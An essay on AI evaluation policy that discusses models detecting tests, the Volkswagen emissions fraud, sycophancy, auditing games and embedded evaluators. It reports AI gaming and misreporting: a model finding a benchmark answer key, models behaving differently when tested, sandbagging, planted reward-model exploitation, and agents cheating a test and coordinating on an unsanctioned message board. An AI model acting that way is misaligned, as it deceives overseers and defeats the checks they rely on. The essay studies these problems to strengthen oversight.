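A model can also work out that someone is testing it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Its Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark that measures how well models find information on the web. The questions were so oddly specific that the model suspected a benchmark. It worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. Nobody had trained it on the answers, so keeping the questions out of its training data would not have prevented this.

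Models don't always mention it when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic developed a method for translating a model's internal activity into words, and found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of destructive coding and under 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to take part. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they encouraged it.

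Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a measure of the gap, which they call the evaluation differential:

*ED* = *P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>

*P*<sub>T</sub> is how often a model shows some behaviour in conditions that resemble a test, and *P*<sub>D</sub> is how often it does so in conditions that resemble ordinary use. In one example, a model schemes (covertly pursues its own goals) in 5% of tests, and the developer accepts up to 10%. If the evaluation differential (*P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>) is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of ordinary use, so it passes the test but exceeds the developer's limit once in use.

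They also prove that an average score can't reveal the gap between a model's honesty in tests and in ordinary use. If an evaluator runs half the trials in each setting and reports only the average, a model that is always honest in tests and never honest in ordinary use scores 50%, and so does a model that is honest half the time in both. To show the difference, the evaluator has to report the two settings separately. Many fixed tests don't include ordinary use, so running them more often wouldn't help.

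The wording of a question can matter even when a model doesn't suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured how often models tell users what they want to hear. The rate differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was a question. A list that fixes the wording of each question therefore measures a model's response to that wording, and may be a poor guide to its response to other wordings.

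It can also be hard to tell whether a model has really improved. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme. The models took fewer covert actions afterwards but also became more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

An evaluator could compare the trials in which a model mentions that it might be in a test with those in which it doesn't, but there may be too few of the second kind. If the model mentions this in 950 of 1,000 trials and misbehaves at a rate of 2% in the other 50, the evaluator would expect to see only one example of misbehavior. The model might also have suspected a test in those 50 trials without mentioning it.

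A list of tests is better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because the model may recognize that it is being tested. If it writes working malware in a test, it can write malware, whether or not it recognized the test. If it declines, the evaluator still has to ask whether it would decline in ordinary use.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

The most famous case of a product programmed to detect its test is Volkswagen's diesel cars. US regulators certified cars by running them through a prescribed driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen programmed its diesels to detect this cycle from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers, and to use their full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

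Volkswagen sold these cars in the US for about six years before regulators discovered the fraud. The first evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who weren't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had paid them to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. The council expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use the results to argue for stricter rules in Europe.

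The researchers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them through cities, on motorways and up hills. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory. The BMW's results made it unlikely that road driving or faulty equipment explained the Volkswagens' high results on the road.

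California's air regulator then investigated. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but the regulator tested them again and found their emissions were still too high. One of its most useful methods was to change the official test slightly by running one part of the standard cycle over and over, and emissions rose as the test went on. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the next year.

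The US Environmental Protection Agency could have done this work itself, because its rules already said that it "may" test cars under normal driving conditions when investigating a possible cheating device. It had relied mainly on laboratory tests for diesel cars, and it warned manufacturers only after the scandal that it would add tests of this kind. Like the notified bodies that never visited PIP unannounced, it made little use of a power it already had.

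But freedom to investigate wasn't enough. The European Commission's research centre found in 2011 that diesel cars emitted several times more nitrogen oxides on the road than the limits for laboratory tests allowed. European authorities didn't expose Volkswagen's fraud, partly because their rules applied the limits to the laboratory test. US regulators could use road results to start an investigation and then threaten to keep new cars off the market. The EU has since added quotas for checking cars already in use and a compulsory road test for new types of car, in which the route and driving conditions can vary.

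The comparison with AI is close but not exact. Volkswagen's engineers chose the signals that their software used, so investigators could hope to identify them. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, from clues that its developer doesn't know about. AI evaluators also have no simple equivalent of testing a car on a public road. They can study real conversations, but they can't wait until a user attempts a biological attack to find out how the model responds.

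### What lists do well

Despite these faults, a list guarantees that someone at least looks at each risk on it. A Chinese company that considers gender discrimination unimportant still can't leave it out of its question bank without departing from the standard. The benchmarks that developers commonly reported in 2025 barely covered loss of control, so a rule that named it would have required testing beyond ordinary practice.

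A common test also makes results easier to compare. Gerchick and colleagues could combine results from 11 auditors in one dataset because the law required all of them to calculate the same ratio. But the auditors still interpreted this simple formula differently. Under the law's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1 because each group is compared with the most selected group, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. A named test for something as complicated as deception would need much more detailed instructions.

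Regulators can make a list harder to game by changing the questions, but this makes results harder to compare. If a model scores 92% one month and 95% on a new set of questions the next, it may have improved or the new questions may be easier. Exam boards face the same problem and often solve it by repeating a few secret questions in every version. An AI regulator could do the same if developers didn't see the questions, but a model normally runs on its developer's own computers, which can record everything an evaluator types. The European Commission's power to make a provider switch off such logging would therefore be useful even for a fixed list.

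## What does open-ended testing of AI find, and what limits it?

Open-ended testing can reveal faults that nobody has written a test for, but someone has to act on what the testers notice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

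### Testers whose doubts didn't count

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update. It had run its usual sets of test questions and safety evaluations, tried the update on a small number of users, and asked experienced staff to spend time talking to the model, which it informally called "vibe checks". The test scores generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model.

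None of the tests OpenAI ran before a release measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some of its researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good results from automated tests and user trials against a few people's vague unease. It relied on the results and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison, commenting the day OpenAI's account appeared, thought the biggest mistake was letting those results outweigh the vibe checks (Willison, 2025).

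The testers had been free to try whatever they liked, but OpenAI had no rule about how much their doubts should count. Unlike a failed safety evaluation, a tester's bad feeling could not block a release. Some of the fixed tests had the same weakness, because OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating made-up facts) more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model. A rule that an evaluator "shall test for deception" would have changed little here, because OpenAI already did so.

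In OpenAI's defence, none of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. A company that held back every model that struck someone as odd might never release one. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days while the testers worked out what was bothering them.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes run an early trial with volunteers. The first promise gives open-ended testing some influence, though OpenAI still decides how much unease among testers is enough to block a release. The new sycophancy tests add a fixed check for a fault that testers had partly noticed and users then made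 obvious.

### Searching for a planted objective

We can't tell from the GPT-4o case how often open-ended testing works, because nobody knows how many other faults the testers missed. Researchers can get a better idea by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) and called it an auditing game.

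Researchers trained a model to give whatever answers it believed would score highly with reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. The model learned about a long list of supposed quirks in these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. It exploited these quirks, adding chocolate even to dishes it would spoil. Its training also discouraged it from admitting this.

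Four teams that knew nothing about the objective had three days to investigate the model. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used a mix of prompting, searches of the training data, and interpretability (studying a model's internal activity). The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find the objective.

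This supports the argument for deeper access in *Expanding External Access*, the January 2026 study of what developers give external evaluators. It describes three levels:

- **Lowest:** evaluators can prompt the model but get minimal information about it.
- **Middle:** evaluators can see some of the model's workings and get substantial information.
- **Highest:** evaluators have full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information.

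The study treats the time evaluators get as a separate question. Every team in the auditing game had three days, so lack of time alone doesn't explain why the fourth team failed.

Four teams are too few to show that access made the difference, since the fourth team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The teams also knew they were investigating a model for something concerning. An evaluator of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide when to stop looking.

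AI agents can now play the same game. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Agents have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably do better. In *AuditBench*, a 2026 collection of 56 models with planted faults, the investigating agent did best with tools that only prompt the model, which complicates the case for giving investigators access to a model's internals. Perhaps such access helps people with three days more than it helps an agent that can try thousands of prompts.

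A later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), was less encouraging. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which ones they were, even with access to the models' internals. Training a model on a single correct example did bring out hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. This hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because permission to fine-tune would let the evaluator uncover a hidden ability without first proving that it was hidden.

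### What METR found at OpenAI

After the hack of Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three people into its offices to study how its agents had behaved. Two were from METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, was from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked there for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, which the research blog beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

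Agents taking a cybersecurity test found a general way to cheat on it within four hours. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They seemed to join mainly to learn how the test was scored. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

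A fixed test would mostly have recorded which tasks the agents completed. To learn why they cooperated, the investigators had to study the agents' reasoning and communication and follow up on what they found. But everyone already knew from the break-in that something was wrong, so the investigation is better evidence that outsiders with some freedom can explain a fault than that they can discover one.

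OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July. It also had the right to redact the report, although the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they noted. One critic objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation, and called for the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have.

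In a second METR exercise, two researchers, again from METR and Redwood, spent three weeks looking for faults that nobody had yet identified in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. METR reported in October that they had found several weaknesses. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, a gap it has since closed. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this gap, because the fault was in how the company supervised the model.

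Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument more generally. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, points out that external evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident happened much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. Apollo wants to place its own evaluators inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates of the incident and of such tests support the conclusion.

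### Two versions of embedded evaluation

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, though no law required either company to grant such access. Companies including Anthropic also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

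Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR this access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto its publications. The team has company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

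OpenAI made narrower agreements with four organisations in November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will use interpretability to study models during training.

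| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Employee-like | Selected models, records and tests, which differ by assessor |
| **Scope** | Broad: Amodei's pledge covers safety practices, incidents, models and how they are trained | A topic agreed with each assessor |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request the redaction of confidential information |
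| **Publication** | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, with limits that differ between them |

OpenAI describes its work with independent labs as "open-ended testing", but only the methods are open, since outsiders choose how to assess a particular capability. The agreement with METR is somewhat more open, because METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and change direction as it learns. But if METR found signs of a problem in another run, it would presumably need OpenAI's permission to investigate.

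In September, before it signed the agreements, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The principles included giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is reasonable if publishing a weakness would help attackers, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that the company's tests were poor.

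Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the detailed terms. Transluce staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw chains of thought, selected tests and many records of earlier runs. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public won't learn what it finds in the models outsiders know least about. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

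Under a different restriction, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects employees who speak loosely or get a fact wrong. It also gives OpenAI some control over what an employee's criticism leads to, though Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

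Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes the work because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI gave them access voluntarily. Both judgements seem fair. The agreements give outsiders more than a few days of chat access, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, but it has not yet agreed the details with OpenAI.

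### What Anthropic redacted

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic shows how much a right to redact can matter. The report appeared in November and examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours. By comparison, the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident had at most 18 person-days on site, or about 144 hours.

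In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

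An earlier METR review had worse terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. However, they had based the review only on Anthropic's internal report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. A company has more reason to redact when evaluators see more of its confidential work.

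These redactions made METR's work harder for others to judge, but they didn't make its testing any shallower, since its staff had seen the evidence. The same was true to a lesser extent when METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from cases it notes, the companies withheld nothing from the report that was important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, though without its assessment they would have to rely much more on the companies' own claims.

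METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. The disagreement appeared even though Anthropic had the right to redact this review too.

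### Who is qualified to look?

The Code of Practice requires external evaluators to be qualified and independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists similar criteria. Evaluators need expertise in frontier models, including how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

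Few people meet the first condition, and many of them know each other. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and its staff are too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the independence rules that apply to accountants.

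METR's one mild disagreement with Anthropic is weak evidence against the charge that the two are too close. The point about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator who can lose access at any time has a reason to soften its criticism, and an agreement between two organisations can't fully remove that reason. A law could guarantee evaluators access, but finding experts without personal ties to the industry would still take time.

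Money matters less in these arrangements than it did for TÜV Rheinland. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, and Transluce isn't accepting any from OpenAI, although both rely on the developers for free computing. But OpenAI has to approve Transluce's staff before they start, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but an evaluator might still hesitate to propose someone who had criticised the company.

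Goodfire is the least clear case. Mowshowitz says its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and he thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders can check OpenAI.

### Can anyone compare or repeat the results?

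An open-ended investigation produces a description of whatever the investigators found, while a fixed test produces a score that people can compare with last year's. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

This objection applies much more to the search than to its findings. If an evaluator finds a conversation in which a model deceives its user, anyone with access to the model can repeat the conversation many times and measure how often the deception occurs. OpenAI did something similar when it turned sycophancy into a standard test. This kind of check doesn't require repeating the hunch that led to the discovery, which nobody can do. But when an investigation finds nothing, readers have no result to repeat and must judge the search itself.

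Results also depend on who is testing. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone". A second team helps more if it differs from the first. Suppose three teams each have a 40% chance of finding a fault. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 78%. If they think alike and try the same things, as teams of former colleagues might, the probability could stay close to 40%.

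Evaluators also tend to look for what interests them. Apollo specialises in scheming, and its pilot with OpenAI tests whether models subvert control. All four of OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so none is mainly about biological weapons or the manipulation of large populations. This focus is a sensible response to the summer's incidents, but it leaves other risks to OpenAI's own tests and any others it arranges. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

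A company that writes a list of tests also has interests, as OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework showed, but independent evaluators' interests at least differ from the developer's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint findings with OpenAI, including one from earlier work that models could increasingly favour what a grader wanted over what the user had asked for as reinforcement learning progressed. An organisation with a different speciality might not have looked for this change, which would have been hard to see without testing a model at several points in its training.

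The hardest problem with open-ended testing is that it leaves little record of what nobody tried. If an evaluator skips a deception test that is on a list, readers can see the gap, but if an evaluator with a free choice never thinks of deception, the report may look complete. The new agreements partly address this. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI approved and declined, and Apollo will name the questions it couldn't assess. But these disclosures mostly cover what the developer withheld, and provide much less information about ideas that evaluators quickly dropped or never had.

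Automated agents have an advantage here because software can save every prompt they send and every answer they receive. Someone who doubts a report of no problems can check whether the agents tried a certain kind of question and, if they didn't, have them try it. Human investigators could keep a similar log, but writing down every abandoned idea would take time away from testing.

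## How can a rule require a minimum and still leave room to investigate?

A rule can require specific tests and also set aside time for open-ended investigation, but its drafter has to decide how much to leave to the evaluator. Legal scholars usually describe this as a choice between rules, which fix the details in advance, and standards, which set a broad duty that someone interprets later.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually take more effort to write than standards, because the drafter has to work out in advance what people should do. Standards take more effort to apply, because everyone who follows or enforces them has to work it out again. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often and in much the same form.

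Suppose, using invented figures, that a detailed rule on testing for deception takes 1,000 hours to write and 10 hours to apply to each model, while a broad standard takes 100 hours to write and 40 to apply. The rule takes less time overall once it has been applied to more than 30 models. If developers release 12 frontier models a year and the rule stays useful for five years, it will take 1,600 hours in total, compared with 2,500 for the standard. If the rule becomes outdated after one year, it will have taken 1,120 hours, compared with 580 for the standard.

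Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from when someone decides its content. A clause that reserves 40 hours for free investigation contains almost no detail about testing, but the drafter has fixed the number of hours in advance. A rule can therefore require a minimum amount of effort and leave the method open.

### Starting broad and becoming specific

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start by requiring frontier AI developers to follow high-level principles, with a few specific rules where these are already possible. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, and governments would urgently build regulators' expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time, some faster than others.

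The proposal rests on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that the field's risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's interest, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The last two assumptions are that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong.

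The assumptions about regulators are the least reliable. A regulator who knows too little to write a good test for deception may also struggle to judge whether a company's test is good enough. Without close oversight, principles would let developers decide what counts as compliance. El Filali and Bedar think Article 55 of the AI Act does this.

Large companies might also hold back on purpose. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that sets a broad standard, then estimates companies' costs from what they do before fixing the final requirement. A small company can't affect that requirement, but a large one can, for instance by doing little so that compliance looks expensive. Fixing the rule in advance removes this opportunity.

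The concern seems realistic for frontier AI, because there are only a few large developers and their practice helps determine what counts as "state-of-the-art" testing. But the same companies can lobby over the text of a rule. In the model, standards are also preferable when the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost, which is certainly the case for AI testing.

### Minimum inspections at nuclear plants

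The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has combined required inspections with inspectors' judgement since 2000. Its baseline programme applies to every operating nuclear power plant and sets a minimum number of samples for each inspection procedure. A sample is one thing to check, such as fire protection in one part of the plant or a decision by the plant's engineers that faulty equipment can still do its job. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the current chapter of its inspection manual, the number of completed samples "must be greater than or equal to the minimum number".

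Inspectors choose the samples and concentrate on equipment and activities that could pose the greatest risk. The NRC also accepts that written procedures can't anticipate everything, so inspectors "are expected to exercise initiative in conducting inspections".

In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Baseline Inspection Program* (2004), senior inspectors described checking 19 to 25 of the 1,000 to 2,000 engineering decisions of this kind that a plant made. If 5% of those decisions were wrong, a random sample of 19 would miss all the wrong ones about 38% of the time, since 0.95<sup>19</sup> ≈ 0.38. An inspector would need to sample 59 decisions to bring that chance below 5%. One of the programme's designers thought 50 or 60 samples per procedure would be impossible.

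The NRC therefore depends on inspectors knowing where to look. Its statistician considered this acceptable if inspectors used their knowledge of the plant well, but warned that the results might not apply beyond the samples. Similarly, an AI evaluator who tries only the most promising prompts may show that a model can deceive people, but can't estimate how often it does so.

The NRC sets a target of at least 50 hours a year at each plant for inspections at night, at weekends and on holidays, at times the plant can't easily predict. This is the closest it comes to reserving hours for inspectors to investigate whatever they like. It also stations inspectors permanently at each plant, where they tour the site and keep track of emerging problems. The time they spend doing this doesn't count towards the baseline inspections, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).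 In 2004 a senior executive told the auditors that the minimum number of samples would not provide enough information without these permanent inspectors.

The same audit suggests that inspectors can easily come to treat a minimum as a maximum. They had done only the minimum for two cycles, although nearly every senior manager wanted them to do more. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found no criteria for when to do more "aside from available time". The NRC has since listed factors to consider, including how much risk the equipment poses and what other work an extra sample would replace.

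In July 2025 the NRC told inspectors to aim for the minimum instead of the higher, "nominal" number it had expected. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports that the commissioners voted for further changes on 25 March 2026. Together with the 2025 changes and proposed cuts to security inspections, these would reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%, from 2,012 a year to about 1,250 at a typical site with two reactors.

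These cuts don't show that the old minimum had failed. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff noted that the number of events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years. Congress and the president had also told the agency to become more efficient. Still, whoever drafts an AI rule should expect many evaluators to do only the minimum, and should set that minimum at a level that would be acceptable if they did nothing more.

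The review also shows a risk to reserved hours. NRC staff assessed each procedure partly by how many findings it produced per hour, although they acknowledged that an inspection can be valuable even when it finds nothing. Inspectors who investigate AI models freely will often find nothing. A regulator that judged this work by findings per hour might cut it first, even if a rare finding was the most important of the year.

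### Required surprises and quotas

Auditors of company accounts have a duty to be somewhat unpredictable, because an employee who knows which records they will check can hide fraud elsewhere. Under the PCAOB's AS 2301, the auditor "should incorporate an element of unpredictability in the selection of auditing procedures" from year to year. AS 2401, the PCAOB's standard on fraud, suggests surprise visits to count cash. ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, uses "shall" for the same duty.

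It is hard to tell how well these clauses work. An auditor could interpret "an element" as one extra test on a minor account, and the audit file would appear to comply. The unannounced repeat measurements in Gujarat and the altered driving cycle that helped expose Volkswagen are better evidence that surprise itself works. An AI evaluator could add surprise by replacing a fifth of a deception benchmark's questions for each evaluation.

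A rule can also set a quota of checks and let the regulator choose the targets. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU adopted Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. Each country's authorities "shall" make at least one check a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five. Authorities that make more than five checks must devote at least 20% of them to emissions tests. A country that registered 2 million new vehicles therefore has to make at least 50 checks, including 10 emissions tests, but its authorities can pick the models that look most suspicious.

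A quota stops an authority from leaving its power unused, as most notified bodies did with unannounced visits before 2013. It guarantees the number of checks but not their depth, so an authority short of money could choose the cheapest ones. A quota added to Article 92 of the AI Act might require the AI Office to evaluate at least two models of its choosing each year. With so few required, the Office could test each model thoroughly, and it wouldn't have to wait for a company's answers to prove insufficient.

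### Written reasons, triggers and expiry dates

A rule can let evaluators skip a required test if they record why. NRC inspectors need a manager's approval to complete fewer samples than the minimum, and they have to record the reason. If a plant has no suitable activity to inspect, they don't have to inspect something trivial to reach the minimum, but under NRC policy a note "shall be added" to explain the gap. Each regional office can miss at most three procedures a year, with no more than one at any plant, and normally has to complete the missed procedures by the end of March.

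Such records are useful only if someone checks them. The NRC reported that it had completed 100% of its baseline inspections in 2002, but the Inspector General found that the documentation didn't fully support this. In AI testing, lack of time would probably be the most common reason for skipping a test. Recording this reason would still be informative if the evaluator also published how many days the developer had allowed for testing.

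Evidence of a problem can also trigger a duty to do more. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 14*, which the board has since renumbered, an auditor who discovers a new risk "should modify his or her audit procedures or perform additional procedures". A trigger on its own is weak because somebody has to find the evidence first, as the *Schmitt* case showed.

The NRC sets a minimum level of inspection and a trigger for investigating further. Its guidance describes the baseline programme as "indicative and not diagnostic". Routine inspections look for signs of trouble, and supplemental ones investigate the causes. The NRC grades findings as green, white, yellow or red, and anything worse than green generally leads to supplemental inspection. In 2004, baseline inspections made up 93% of the inspection programme and plant-specific ones 5%.

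Whether a trigger works depends on where the threshold is set and whether inspectors agree on it. NRC inspectors document a finding only if it is "more than minor", and regional offices used to interpret this very differently. The difference in the number of green findings they recorded peaked in 2013. Guidance and training in 2015 made them more consistent, but NRC staff noted that the training was given only once and that its effect faded as inspectors left. AI evaluators would probably disagree even more about "signs of deception", so a rule that used this phrase would need examples of what counts.

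The NRC normally leaves plants to track minor findings, which saves inspectors work but could hide a pattern. A small oddity in an AI model may be worth recording even if it doesn't justify further testing, because another evaluator might notice the same thing.

Lists can also have an expiry date. The NRC's baseline programme had none and changed slowly. It required 2,165 hours a year in 2000 and 2,012 hours 25 years later, a fall of only 7%, although the industry's safety record had improved far more. The NRC revised individual procedures in the meantime, but its full review came after a 2024 law required it to look for improvements.

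That review concluded that the basic inspection areas were still right. But reactors change slowly, while a list of AI tests could be out of date within months. A rule could make each named test lapse after a year unless the regulator renewed it. A regulator that was too busy or under political pressure might let a useful test lapse, so the rule would also need a broad duty that didn't expire.

Regular revision could make a list longer, as it did with auditors' red flags. To prevent this, the NRC expects new inspections to replace existing ones or fit into them where possible, and normally offsets any increase with a cut elsewhere. A similar limit on AI tests would protect time for investigation.

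### One clause in five wordings

The choice of device changes how a clause on deception works in practice. In the table, the hurried evaluator wants to finish quickly, the diligent one wants to find problems, and the developer wants to comply with as little testing as possible.

| Wording | Hurried evaluator | Diligent evaluator | Developer doing the least |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The evaluator may test for deception." | Skips the test | Tests in depth if there is time | Hires an evaluator that rarely tests for deception |
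| "The evaluator may test for deception, and shall publish its reasons if it does not." | Skips the test and blames lack of time | Tests, or explains what prevented it | Allows only a few days, which gives the evaluator an excuse |
| "The evaluator shall run the standard deception benchmark." | Runs it once with the default settings | Runs it carefully and investigates in any time left | Trains the model on similar questions |
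| "The evaluator shall investigate whether the model deceives people." | Asks a few questions and writes a short report | Chooses methods that suit the model and follows up odd results | Hires an evaluator with low standards |
| "The evaluator shall run the standard deception benchmark, then spend at least 40 hours investigating deception by methods of its choice." | Runs the benchmark and fills 40 hours with easy work | Uses the 40 hours on whatever looked suspicious | Allows exactly 40 hours, with poor access |

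The diligent evaluator does useful work under all five wordings, though running the benchmark takes some of its time. The wording makes more difference to the other two. Adding a duty to give reasons takes little effort and makes omissions visible, but an evaluator with an easy excuse still won't run the test.

Reserved hours are easier to check than the Code of Practice's open-ended testing, which has no set minimum. They also remove much of the reason to rush, because an evaluator who has to work 40 hours anyway gains little by finishing early. Even half-hearted testing will probably reveal more in 40 hours than in one, though nobody can force a bored evaluator to think hard.

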